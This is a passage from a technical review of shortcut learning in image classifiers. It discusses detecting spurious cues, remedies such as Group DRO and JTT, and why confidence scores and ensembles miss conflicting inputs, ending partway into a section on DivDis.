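To measure detectability, Drenkow and colleagues train a network to predict the property from the image, then calculate the mutual information between its predictions and the true values. Each prediction comes from a network that did not train on that image. Disease can also change how an image looks, as it does with skin lesions. If one clinic saw most of the cancers, a network could guess the clinic by recognising cancer, even if the clinic's camera left no trace. The researchers therefore train separate networks for the malignant and benign images, so that recognising the disease no longer helps.

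They applied this to the 25,331 training images of ISIC 2019, a public collection of skin lesions, leaving out images with missing records.

| Property | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

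The year and the image's original dimensions were the most likely shortcuts. The dimensions were still detectable after the team had resized and cropped every image to the same format, probably because they are a proxy for the camera or the clinic. Skin colour was fairly easy to detect but carried no information about malignancy in this collection, so it would not help a network classify the images.

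A utility of 0.05 is roughly what a two-valued property would score if it matched a balanced two-way label 63% of the time. To test how much harm a utility this small can do, the team inserted an artificial watermark into the images and varied how well it predicted the label. They then trained classifiers and tested them on images where the watermark pointed to the wrong label. They measured the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random malignant image above a random benign one (0.5 is guessing). When the watermark's utility matched that of the riskiest real properties, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, because the watermark was perfectly visible and the test completely reversed the correlation, so a change of clinic would usually lower the AUC less.

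*Data AUDIT* (2023), the forerunner of the method, reports that it reliably identified nearly imperceptible artefacts in medical images, using results from hundreds of trained models. But an audit of this kind can't determine whether a classifier *should* use a property, which Drenkow and colleagues say still needs domain expertise. Age, for example, had some utility in the skin data, and a dermatologist might well want a classifier to take it into account. The audit's scores also describe the dataset, so they show what a network could exploit but not whether a particular network does so.

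### Comparing accuracy within groups

After training a classifier, the engineer can divide the test images by the suspected cue and score each group separately. The Warwick team did this with biomarkers that tend to occur together. BRAF mutations, for example, often accompany microsatellite instability (MSI), a separate tumour feature that doctors also test for. A network might therefore predict BRAF mutations by recognising MSI, but this wouldn't help it tell which tumours have the mutation in a group where all of them have MSI.

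The study included 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer, according to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026). Performance often dropped substantially when the researchers divided the cases by linked biomarkers, by grade or by the total number of mutations. Predicting MSI itself in colorectal cancer was one of the affected tasks. The two published summaries don't give the size of each drop, so they support the general pattern better than any claim about a particular biomarker.

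Accuracy within subgroups can hide a shortcut that the AUC reveals. In an invented set of 100 tumours, 50 have MSI and 50 do not, and the BRAF mutation is present in 40 of the first group and 5 of the second. A rule that predicts the mutation only when MSI is present is right for 85 of the 100 tumours. Its accuracy is still 80% within the MSI group and 90% within the other. But the rule gives every tumour in a group the same answer, so its AUC falls from about 0.85 overall to 0.5 in each group.

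A drop within groups can also have causes other than a shortcut. High-grade tumours may be harder to tell apart, and small groups give noisy scores. With 25 images and a true accuracy of 60%, the measured accuracy is often ten points too high or too low. The researchers call for stratified tests and also permutation tests, which shuffle values at random to see how large an effect chance alone can produce.

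The comparison is impossible when a group is empty. Held-out source photographs, for example, include no dim mugs to score.

### Changing one cue in an image

If the groups are empty, the engineer can make the missing images, for example by darkening a photograph of a mug and leaving everything else unchanged. If the classifier's label then changes to "bowl", the change in brightness caused it.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, used this method to expose an unnoticed shortcut in ImageNet. Many training images in the "carton" class (cardboard boxes) have Chinese text across the middle, apparently the names and contacts of box factories, but none of the carton images in the validation set do. The researchers laid a transparent Chinese watermark over every validation image and called the result ImageNet-W. Accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 percentage points across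 the models they tested, and by 26.7 points for an ordinary ResNet-50, from 76.1% to 49.4%.

Part of that drop probably has nothing to do with cartons, since text across the middle of a picture also obscures the object. For one version of CLIP, a large model trained to match images with captions, accuracy fell by 4.4 points while the average probability of "carton" rose by only 0.01 of a point. Almost none of the images it got wrong can have become cartons. The better evidence is what happened to the real cartons. If the watermark had merely been in the way, accuracy on them should have fallen. Instead it rose, by 26.7 points on average and by 12 even for that version of CLIP. (Each ImageNet class has 50 validation images, so one carton is worth two points.)

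Stojnić and colleagues devised a similar test for compression, which people can hardly see. Their classifier labels a picture by finding the most similar pictures in a labelled collection. In one condition, the pictures from the correct class have the same compression settings as the test picture, and the others have different ones. In the other, the pictures from the wrong classes share its settings. If compression didn't affect the network's predictions, the two accuracies would be equal. They differed, and the gap was consistently larger for networks trained on ImageNet-21k, where compression correlated more strongly with class, than for networks trained on the 1,000-class version.

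Because the training recipes for the two collections differed slightly, the team also directly controlled the correlation between JPEG settings and class. They defined 22 combinations of settings, assigned one to each ImageNet class, and varied the share of images that used their class's assigned combination. As that share rose, a ResNet-50 became easier to distract and less accurate on the original test images. But its accuracy rose on test images recompressed to match the training data, so testing only on those would have suggested that the network was improving.

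Editing an image to see whether the prediction changes tests only the edited cues. Brightness, compression and watermarks are easy to edit, and backgrounds are harder. The effect of the hospital where a scan was made is almost impossible to edit, because it may alter the image in dozens of small ways. A clumsy edit can also change the prediction because the edited image looks strange, even if the classifier doesn't rely on the cue.

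### What heat maps cannot show

Many engineers start with a heat map, also called a saliency map, which colours the pixels that most affect the classifier's output. It can suggest possible shortcuts. For example, Li and colleagues found that ResNet-50's maps for carton pictures highlighted the area around the watermark.

A heat map can reveal a watermark because a watermark has a location. Consider instead a classifier that averages all $n$ pixel values and compares the result with a threshold. Changing any one pixel changes the average by $1/n$ times as much, so a map of these effects is uniform and identical for every image, and it doesn't reveal that the classifier uses brightness. Compression traces are also spread across the image. Other cues are part of the object itself. If all the mugs were red, a map centred on the mug would look the same whether the classifier used the colour or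 the handle. A heat map can show which part of an image a classifier uses, but identifying the cue still requires changing it and checking the effect on the output.

### Remedies that use the exceptions

The standard remedies for a partial correlation all give more influence to the images that don't follow it. The Waterbirds dataset has such a correlation by design. It consists of birds cut out of photos and pasted onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of waterbirds in the training set appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Each image belongs to one of four groups, depending on the type of bird and the background.

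In a hypothetical collection of 1,000 such images, half of them waterbirds, the background rule is right on 950 images and wrong on the 50 exceptions, an average error of 5%. The best rule based on the bird might have an error rate of 8% in every group, because some birds are hard to identify. Standard training minimizes average error, so it would select the background rule.

Group DRO (short for distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the error of the worst group instead:

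$$\min_f \max_g L_g(f),$$

where $L_g(f)$ is the average error of rule $f$ in group $g$. The background rule now scores 100%, its error on waterbirds on land, and the bird rule scores 8%. During training, the method keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of the groups with the highest current error, and takes each step on the reweighted data. A large network can defeat this by memorising the 50 exceptions, which is one reason to stop training early. Li and colleagues chose the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on separate validation images.

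Group DRO requires a background label for every training image. Just Train Twice (JTT) is meant to work without these labels. It trains a classifier briefly, then trains a second one with extra weight on the training images the first got wrong. If the first classifier has learned the background rule, its mistakes are exactly the 50 exceptions. If each of these counts 20 times, the background rule is wrong on 1,000 of 1,950 weighted images, or 51%, while the bird rule is still wrong on 8%. But someone must choose how long to train the first classifier and how much extra weight to give its mistakes. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) points out that methods that infer the groups still need validation images with group labels to specify which bias to remove.

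Last-layer retraining relies on the network having learned something about birds, even though its final layer mostly uses the background. It freezes the earlier layers and fits a new final layer to a small set with equal numbers of images from all four groups. The background matches the bird in only half of these images, so it doesn't help predict the type of bird. Group subsampling, a cruder alternative, discards images from the larger groups until all four are the same size, then trains the whole network on the remaining images.

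Ahsan and colleagues avoid retraining the classifier altogether. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that re-expresses the classifier's internal activity through many units of which few are active at once. They then find the units whose activity rises and falls with the shortcut, set the top 1% to zero, and pass the reconstructed activity to the old final layer. Their comparison used between 25 and 200 labelled images per group on Waterbirds and on the skin photographs with bandages. These are the worst-group accuracies for ResNet-50, in per cent:

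| Method | Waterbirds, 25 per group | Waterbirds, 200 per group | Skin, 25 per group | Skin, 200 per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 67.9 | 67.9 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| Last-layer retraining | 78.4 | 83.4 | 20.6 | 73.0 |
| Group subsampling | 59.0 | 76.2 | 27.7 | 58.1 |
| Muting shortcut units | 83.3 | 83.6 | 74.9 | 74.8 |

With few labels, last-layer retraining and subsampling could leave the classifier worse than before. With 200 labels per group, muting no longer had an advantage on Waterbirds and had almost none on the skin images. Its advantage also depended on the network. With AlexNet, an older design, and 200 labels per group on Waterbirds, subsampling reached 72.1%, last-layer retraining 57.0% and muting only 50.3%. An engineer with a few dozen labelled exceptions would benefit from trying more than one method and holding back some exceptions to compare them.

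ShortcutProbe looks for the shortcut without group labels. For each class, it gathers held-out images that the classifier correctly assigns to the class and held-out images from other classes that the classifier wrongly assigns to it. Features that both sets share may have caused the prediction without defining the class. Zheng and colleagues train a small module to isolate these features, then retrain the classifier's final layer to stay accurate on the full images but do badly when given only the isolated features. This can work for cues that nobody can name, such as a pattern in certain pixels, provided that the classifier's mistakes on the held-out images reveal them.

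### Suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another

Waterbirds has one planned shortcut, but real photographs often have several. Li and colleagues built UrbanCars to study this. Each picture shows a car pasted onto a background, with a second object to its right, and the task is to tell city cars such as sedans from country cars such as trucks. The background (for example, an alley or a forest road) and the second object (a fire hydrant or a cow) each match the type of car in 95% of training images, independently of each other. So both match in 90.25% of images, only one in 9.5%, and neither in 0.25%.

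A ResNet-50 with standard training scored 97.6% on images in the same proportions as the training set. Its accuracy fell by 15.3 points when only the background was wrong, 11.2 points when only the object was wrong, and 69.2 points when both were wrong. The last drop left it at 28.4%, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

Group DRO reduced reliance on both shortcuts when trained with labels for both. With background labels alone, the background gap shrank to 4.2 points, but the object gap grew to 26.9, more than twice the gap under standard training. With object labels alone, the object gap almost vanished, but the background gap doubled to 31.4. This happens because when the groups depend only on the car and the background, the extra object still matches the car in 95% of the images in every group. A classifier that relies on the object therefore has a worst-group error of only 5%,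 so Group DRO doesn't rule it out.

JTT had the same problem, but because its results depended on when the first classifier stopped training. After one pass through the data, that classifier's predictions agreed with the background 82.6% of the time and with the object 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. When training stopped after one pass, the classifier's mistakes mostly revealed its reliance on the background, and the final classifier relied more on the object. Stopping after two passes had the opposite effect, and no single stopping point revealed reliance on both the background and the object.

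Some remedies avoided this trade-off. Pezeshki and colleagues' penalty on large scores, from their work on gradient starvation, cut the gap for images with both cues wrong from 69.2 to 36.1 points without any group labels, but it barely reduced the gap for images with only the background wrong. Li and colleagues' own method, Last Layer Ensemble, cut the gap for images with both cues wrong to 5.9 points. It trains several final layers on one shared network, each on images with a different cue altered. Another layer estimates which alteration a new image resembles and weights the other layers accordingly. The method requires knowing the cues beforehand and being able to alter them.

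The UrbanCars results, in which gaps double, are a better reason than the ImageNet results to retest for *all* known cues after fixing one. On ImageNet, training with altered textures made the network rely less on texture, while the increase in carton accuracy caused by the watermark grew from 30 points to 36, a difference of three photographs. The drop in overall accuracy on ImageNet-W also grew only slightly, from 25.4 points to 25.9.

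### Large pretrained models

A team that starts from a large pretrained model inherits the shortcuts in its training data. Li and colleagues found that larger models and more data generally reduced the effect of the watermark but didn't eliminate it in any model they tested. CLIP may have learned it from LAION, a collection of captioned web images that also contains watermarked cartons. Some models relied less on one cue but more on another. SWAG was trained on 3.6 billion images. When only a new final layer was fitted to it, it lost 10.4 points on images with mismatched backgrounds, while a network of the same design trained on ImageNet alone lost 5.4. Fine-tuning all of SWAG reduced the drop to 4.4 points, so how a team adapts a model can matter as much as which model it picks.

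The models discussed above date from 2022 and 2023. Stojnić and colleagues' results from August 2026 cover models trained on captions (CLIP and SigLIP), on class labels, and on images alone (DINO and DINOv2). The team froze each model and trained a linear classifier on its output to recover an image's compression settings or the make of the camera. The outputs contained traces of this information to varying degrees. The DINO family was among the less sensitive, which the researchers attribute to its training without labels or captions.

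To test whether the correlations in web data cause this sensitivity, they trained new models on three sets of 6.4 million captioned images. One set had the natural association between topic and camera settings, and they selected the other two to make it stronger in one and weaker in the other. Strengthening the association consistently made the models easier to distract, and weakening it tended to make them harder to distract. This is good evidence that the training data are responsible, at least in the smaller networks they could train from scratch.

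The remedy adds one linear layer after the frozen model. A second small classifier is trained to predict the JPEG settings from the layer's output, while the layer is trained to prevent this and keep its output close to the original. Although the layer was trained only on compression, it also reduced traces of resizing and of the camera. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed the same or rose slightly. On drawings, sketches and corrupted images, the most sensitive models often gained accuracy, while DINOv2 sometimes lost it.

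Stojnić and colleagues say this contradicts the finding that suppressing one shortcut amplifies others. The two results may be compatible. Compression, resizing and camera hardware all leave faint, fine-grained patterns, and a network probably detects them with the same features, so removing those features weakens every cue that depends on them. A cow and a forest road have little in common at that level, so a network that loses one can still use the other. If this is right, engineers can expect a fix to carry over between similar cues but should doubt that it will carry over between different kinds. Nobody seems to have tested both kinds in one experiment.

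### When there are no exceptions

Reweighting cannot help under complete correlation. In the mug photographs, the brightness rule and the shape rule both have zero error on every image, so the weighted error $\sum_i v_i \ell_i$ is zero for both rules for any choice of image weights $v_i$.

The two-weight classifier shows that reweighting doesn't even change the path of training. If image $i$ has weight $v_i$, its steps become

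$$\Delta w_b = 3\,\eta\,v_i\,(1-p), \qquad \Delta w_s = \eta\,v_i\,(1-p).$$

The factor $v_i$ multiplies the updates to both weights, so the brightness weight still grows three times as fast as the shape weight, whatever values of $v_i$ are chosen. The penalty on large scores doesn't help this classifier either, because it shrinks the two weights in the same 3:1 proportion.

When the shortcut always agrees with the label, each method fails for a different reason. Two of group DRO's four groups are empty. JTT's first classifier, once it has learned brightness, makes no mistakes that involve brightness, and if it makes any others, the second classifier will concentrate on those. Last-layer retraining has no balanced set to train on. Muting units fails because the units that follow brightness and the units that follow shape are equally correlated with the shortcut, so correlation can't identify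 which ones to silence. The same is true of Lee and colleagues' completely correlated version of Waterbirds.

The most direct remedy is to collect exceptions. Ten dim mugs and ten bright bowls would fill the empty cells of the table, although more would be better. If engineers can't get new photographs, they can create exceptions by editing existing images. Randomly pasting the watermark onto training images of every class cut ResNet-50's loss on ImageNet-W from 25.4 points to 5.8. For traces of cameras and compression, Stojnić and colleagues found that combining colour changes, blurring and conversion to greyscale during training worked well. This combination also raised accuracy on sketches from 26.4% to 30.0% in a ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet.

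Both remedies require knowing what the shortcut is, and the second also requires a way to alter it without damaging the intended cue. If a hospital has scanned its sickest patients on only one machine, its staff may not suspect that the machine is the shortcut, and they can't rescan the patients if they do. The only images that break the link between machine and illness are then among the target images, which have no labels.

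## Why ordinary confidence scores miss conflicting inputs

If the source data contain no exceptions to the shortcut, a warning on target images that break it would at least limit the damage. Most classifiers attach a confidence score to every label, but distrusting labels with low scores often misses these conflicting inputs, because the score comes from the same rule as the label.

### Softmax confidence

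The last layer of a network produces one score $s_k$ for each possible label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

The softmax confidence is the largest of these probabilities. For example, scores of 3, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the confidence is 0.84. With two labels, the formula becomes the logistic function of the difference between the two scores, the same function used in the two-weight classifier.

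Softmax confidence shows how far an image is from this particular classifier's decision boundary. It contains no information about the label that another explanation of the source data would give. The two-weight classifier, trained until a bright mug scores 5, labels a dim mug "bowl" with 0.982 confidence, compared with 0.993 for the bright mug.

In this example, a confidence threshold of 0.99 would catch the dim mug because the small shape weight slightly lowers its confidence, but real photographs vary in brightness. A mug with a brightness of −3.67 instead of −3 gets a score of −5, so the classifier labels it "bowl" with the full 0.993 confidence, and the wrong label passes the threshold. A mug in slightly weaker light than usual, with a brightness of 2.3, gets the correct label but would be rejected because its confidence is only 0.981.

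### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the labels it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Modern networks are often overconfident. The usual fix is temperature scaling, which divides every score by a constant $T$ before the softmax. Engineers choose $T$ so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out source images. A $T$ of 2 would lower the bright mug's confidence from 0.993 to 0.924 and the dim mug's from 0.982 to 0.881. Temperature scaling never changes a label, and with two labels it never changes which of two images has the higher confidence.

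Under complete correlation, temperature scaling makes the problem worse. The brightness rule is right on every held-out source photograph, so the best temperature makes the classifier more confident. Using target labels to set the temperature could improve calibration without helping to identify mistakes. In the mug example, the brightness rule is right on 900 of the 1,000 target images, so a classifier that followed it and gave every label a confidence of exactly 0.9 would be perfectly calibrated on them, but its confidence would be the same for the 100 mistakes as for the correct labels.

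In *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet. CLIP was well calibrated before fine-tuning. Afterwards, its average confidence on ImageNet-A, a much harder set of photographs, was above 0.7, but it was right only 37% of the time. Rescaling its confidence with a temperature chosen on ordinary ImageNet images did not correct this overconfidence on the shifted images.

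Two changes to the fine-tuning reduced the overconfidence. Label smoothing trains the network towards a probability of, say, 0.8 for the correct label instead of 1, and Mixup trains it on blends of two images and their labels. Neither method targets conflicting inputs. Smoothing the labels of the mug photographs would lower the network's confidence when it uses the brightness rule, but would add no information about shape.

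### Images with the shortcut but no object

Confidence can be high even when the image contains nothing to classify. A bright photograph of an empty table has a shape value of 0, but the two-weight classifier gives it a score of 4.5 and labels it "mug" with a confidence of 0.989. A brighter photograph would get a higher confidence. Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove a general version of this for a simplified model of the data. If a linear classifier gives any weight to the shortcut, then for every confidence level below 100%, some input with no features of either class reaches that level.

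They also tested trained networks. Their ResNet-18 classifiers learned Waterbirds with 50%, 70% or 90% of the birds on the matching background, and then had to reject images with no birds. Some of these images were empty scenes of land and water. The others came from two collections of scenes (iSUN and LSUN) and one of house numbers (SVHN). The researchers set each threshold to accept 95% of ordinary bird pictures and counted how many of the unfamiliar images it also accepted, in per cent:

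| Birds on matching background | Empty land and water | iSUN | LSUN | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59.9 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 15.3 |
| 70% | 74.2 | 43.2 | 43.3 | 25.5 |
| 90% | 74.4 | 57.4 | 52.7 | 43.9 |

A stronger correlation made detection worse on all four sets. The effect on the empty scenes is the least certain, because results varied by about 12 points between the four training runs. The correlation doesn't fully explain the failures, because the detector still accepted most of the empty scenes at 50%, where the background carries no information about the bird. It may have accepted them because they look like the backgrounds in the source data.

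The labels are better evidence that the networks relied on the shortcut. On average, the networks labelled 93.9% of the empty water scenes "waterbird" and 80.7% of the empty land scenes "landbird".

The figures in the table use the energy score, which is calculated from the network's raw outputs. Ming and colleagues also tried other scores on the networks trained with 70% matching backgrounds. With plain softmax confidence, the networks accepted 74.7% of the empty scenes and, on average, 47.5% of the other unfamiliar images. The best alternative, which uses activity inside the network, reduced acceptance of the other unfamiliar images to 0.65%, but the networks still accepted 58.3% of the empty scenes. So a score that detects most unfamiliar images can still miss many that contain the shortcut.

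An empty pond is unfamiliar but not conflicting, since it has no bird for the other rule to label. A landbird on a pond would probably be harder to detect, because the network has seen both landbirds and ponds many times.

### Splitting an ensemble's uncertainty

A common next step is to train several classifiers, since disagreement between predictions can't be measured with only one. A deep ensemble, a method from 2017, consists of networks with the same architecture, each trained separately on the same data but with different random starting weights and a different image order. The average of their probabilities is the ensemble's prediction, and the spread between them is a measure of its uncertainty.

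Entropy puts a number on this uncertainty. For a set of probabilities $p$ it is

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k,$$

measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is 0 when one label is certain, and with two labels it reaches its maximum of $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ when both have probability 0.5. If an ensemble has $M$ members with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_M$ and average $\bar p$, the entropy of the average splits into two parts:

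$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + I.$$

The first part is the average entropy of the members, which measures how unsure they are individually. The second, $I$, measures how much they disagree. It is the mutual information between the label and a random choice of member, or how much knowing which member was chosen would reduce the uncertainty about the label. Papers often call the first part aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty.

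Suppose an ensemble has one member that uses shape and one that uses brightness. On a dim mug they give "mug" probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. The average is 0.5, so the total entropy is 0.693 nats. Each member's own entropy is

$$-(0.95 \ln 0.95 + 0.05 \ln 0.05) \approx 0.199,$$

which leaves 0.495 nats of disagreement, allowing for rounding. Now suppose both members give 0.5 because the photograph is too blurred to use. The total is again 0.693, but all of it comes from the members' own uncertainty and the disagreement is zero. The first pattern is typical of a conflicting input and the second of an unclear one, and the averaged probability alone cannot separate them.

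| Members' probabilities of "mug" | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.693 | 0.199 | 0.495 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.95 and 0.50 | 0.588 | 0.446 | 0.142 |
| 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0 |

The last two rows show where the split is less helpful. In the third row, the picture is bright but the object is blurred, so the brightness member is confident and the shape member is not. The image is unclear, yet it produces some disagreement. In the fourth row, both members use brightness and the picture shows a dim mug. All three quantities are the same as for an ordinary dim bowl, so no threshold on any of them could tell the two images apart.

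Researchers dispute whether $I$ is the right measure of what a model has yet to learn. Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, illustrate the dispute with a coin of unknown bias. Some argue that uncertainty about the bias should be greatest when every bias is equally likely, while others argue that it should be greatest when the coin certainly lands the same way every time but nobody knows which way. The entropy split is consistent with the second view, since it gives 0.693 nats when the coin is equally likely to have two heads or two tails, and only 0.193 when all biases are equally likely.

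They argue that shortcuts produce the second kind of uncertainty. At most one rule can be the true relation between image and label, so if several rules give confident but conflicting predictions, at least all but one must rely on something spurious. To test this, they sorted handwritten digits into three classes (1–3, 4–6 and 7–9) and trained ensembles of three networks. In some versions of the data, a colour indicated the class, either across the whole image or in a single pixel. The test images were zeros, which belong to none of the classes.

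With a strong whole-image colour shortcut, the members gave confident but conflicting labels to most of the zeros, and their disagreement was close to its maximum. Without a shortcut, both parts of the uncertainty varied widely from image to image. The single-pixel shortcut had a weaker effect, and when it matched the class in every training image, the members began to agree again later in training.

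This result, though favourable to ensembles, doesn't show that their members had learned different cues. Three networks that all use colour can disagree about an image outside their training range, because the source data don't determine how the colour rule should extend to it. The published plots also cover only the least confident fifth of predictions, and the zeros were unfamiliar images with no correct label. On a conflicting input such as a dim mug, by contrast, the shortcut has a familiar value, so every network that uses it will give the same label. Wimmer and colleagues point out that no conflict appears if all the members learn the same shortcut.

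### Separately trained networks can share a shortcut

Starting from different random weights makes little difference if training always favours the same cue. Suppose one copy of the two-weight classifier starts with a brightness weight of 0.1 and a shape weight of −0.1, and another starts with the signs reversed. Training adds to the brightness and shape weights of both copies in the usual 3:1 ratio. Once a bright mug scores 5, the first copy gives a dim mug a 0.986 probability of being a bowl, and the second gives it 0.977. Their disagreement is about 0.0005 nats.

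Larger networks have more freedom, but training pushes every member of an ensemble towards the easy cue in the same way. Gradient starvation, which *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) also describes, doesn't depend on the random seed, and neither does the faster learning of shortcuts reported in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026). This fits Shah and colleagues' earlier result, in which an ensemble relied on the same simple, noisy number as a single network.

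This risk also exists outside image classification. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which tests ensembles of networks that stand in for engineering simulations, warns that an ensemble whose members have highly correlated solutions gives low uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is wrong.

Lee and colleagues measured the lack of variety directly while testing DivDis. They used an artificial two-class task with three numbers per input and trained sets of two, three and five models. For each model, they calculated the correlation between its prediction and each number, then scaled the correlations to add up to one. They could then plot each model as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for complete reliance on one number.

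The independently trained models all used a roughly equal mix of the three numbers, so their points lay close together. The points for models trained to disagree lay much closer to the corners. Sharing an equal mix is no better for detecting conflicts than sharing one dominant shortcut. If two of the numbers indicate one class and the third indicates the other, models that weight them about equally will all predict the first class.

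The Waterbirds experiment, which removed every source image whose bird and background did not match, shows how this reduces accuracy on images. An ordinary ensemble of two networks had a worst-group accuracy of 34.8%, well above the 7.0% reported for a single network but below the 50% expected from guessing. Using a few labelled target images to pick the better member raised this only to 36.0%. That step should have helped much more if one member had learned to recognise the bird and the other the background. With DivDis, which also had two members, the same step gave 82.4%.

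### When averaging many shortcuts helps

Ensembles nevertheless often improve accuracy under distribution shift. Lin and colleagues argue that this is because a classifier can benefit from using *more* shortcuts, provided the shortcuts fail in different ways.

The paper's example has three classes: dogs, cows and camels. In the source data, the dogs are black and stand on a floor, the cows have dotted fur and stand on grass, and the camels are brown and stand on sand. One network uses the animal's shape and the background, and another uses the animal's shape and fur. Both networks then receive an image of a brown dog on grass.

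| Network | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Both networks are wrong, but their average is right, because the shortcuts point to different animals while shape supports the dog in both. Averaging also helps when there are more cues. Suppose each shortcut independently has a 30% chance of pointing to a particular wrong class. In the theory's worked example, a single network with two reliable cues and three shortcuts fails when all three shortcuts point to that class, which has a 2.7% chance of happening. An average of two such networks with no cues in common fails only when at least five of the six shortcuts point to that class, which has a 1.1% chance.

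To test the theory, the team surrounded digits with 32 coloured patches. Each patch's colour predicted the digit perfectly in training and became random with probability $p$ in the test. At $p = 0.7$, two separately trained networks scored 71.1% and 71.8%, and averaging the two networks gave 78.6%. Blacking out one patch at a time showed that the networks relied on different patches. At $p = 0.9$, the gain from averaging was smaller, from about 26% to 29.3%.

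In a control experiment, all 32 patches had the same colour, which left only one shortcut, and the benefit disappeared. At $p = 0.4$ both networks and their average scored about 64%. A rule that uses only colour should also score 64%, because the colour matches the digit 60% of the time and matches by luck in a tenth of the remaining cases. The same calculation predicts the results at $p = 0.1$, 0.2 and 0.3, so both networks evidently ignored the digit.

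*When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Hidayat, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, examined the cases between these extremes. It is not peer-reviewed, but it has a careful design, with 20 runs behind each of its main results. Hidayat placed black digits on photographs from CIFAR-10 and gave each digit its own set of $N$ backgrounds. A small set is easy to memorise, but as $N$ grows, learning the digit becomes easier than memorising the backgrounds. The main test kept the same backgrounds but shuffled which digits they went with.

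For a small convolutional network trained with squared error, an ensemble of eight helped most at $N = 8$, where accuracy rose from 71.3% to 88.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 8.4 to 26.8 points. At $N = 4$ accuracy rose only from 37.5% to 42.1%, and at $N = 32$ and above a single network already scored over 91%. The share of predictions that matched the background's usual digit fell from 26.9% to 16.3% at $N = 8$. (This share and the 88.4% add up to more than 100%, so the shuffle must have left some digits on their own backgrounds.)

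The gain at $N = 8$ depended on using squared-error loss. Hidayat's comparisons imply that with cross-entropy, which is more common for classifiers, a single network scored about 38% at $N = 8$ and the ensemble about 37%. The largest gain with cross-entropy was 5.3 points, at $N = 16$.

A larger single network could also outperform a small ensemble. At $N = 16$, one network with 369,000 weights scored 25.4 points higher than a pair with 349,000 weights in total, although the interval is wide (7.4 to 42.5 points) and the comparison excludes runs that failed to learn the training task. Larger networks did not always score higher, however. At $N = 8$, the same large network scored 26.6%, compared with 71.3% for the small convolutional network.

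These results are compatible with the failures on Waterbirds. Averaging helps when training runs differ in the cues they use, either because many shortcuts are equally easy or because one shortcut is only slightly easier than the intended cue. Neither Lin and colleagues nor Hidayat tested whether disagreement between members identifies the conflicting images, but the thesis suggests that it would fail when all members follow the background. With the fewest backgrounds per digit, nearly 100% of predictions followed the background, with or without an ensemble. Such members would rarely disagree, even if the digit and background conflicted in every test image.

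## Training classifiers to disagree on unlabelled images

Separately trained networks often learn the same shortcut, so an ensemble meant to detect images whose cues conflict needs training that encourages its members to use different cues. Training them to disagree on unlabelled target images can do this if the cues predict different labels for some of those images.

Suppose an engineer has 1,000 unlabelled target photographs, with 250 each of bright mugs, dim mugs, bright bowls and dim bowls. Without knowing which is which, the engineer can train two classifiers to fit the source labels but disagree on many of these photographs. If the first classifier uses brightness, a second that uses shape fits the source data equally well and disagrees with the first on 500 photographs, while a second that also used brightness would agree with it on all 1,000.

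Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, write this idea as a single objective. For $K$ classifiers $h_1, \dots, h_K$, training minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} L_S(h_i) + \frac{\alpha}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} A_T(h_i, h_j),$$

where $L_S$ is the usual error on the source data, $A_T$ measures how much two classifiers agree on the unlabelled target images, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second part. The two main methods, DivDis and D-BAT, use different measures of agreement. They also organise the training differently.

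### DivDis

DivDis, short for Diversify and Disambiguate, trains one network with several heads. The shared part of the network turns an image into a list of features, and each head is a linear layer that turns those features into label probabilities. Lee and colleagues used two heads in most of their experiments. Each training step takes one batch of labelled source images and one batch of unlabelled target images, and reduces the sum

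$$\sum_i L_{\text{xent}}(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} L_{\text{MI}}(f_i, f_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i L_{\text{reg}}(f_i).$$

The first term is each head's cross-entropy on the source batch, which makes every head fit the source labels. The second term makes the heads differ on the target batch:

$$L_{\text{MI}}(f_i, f_j) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i, \hat y_j) \,\|\, p(\hat y_i)\, p(\hat y_j)\big).$$

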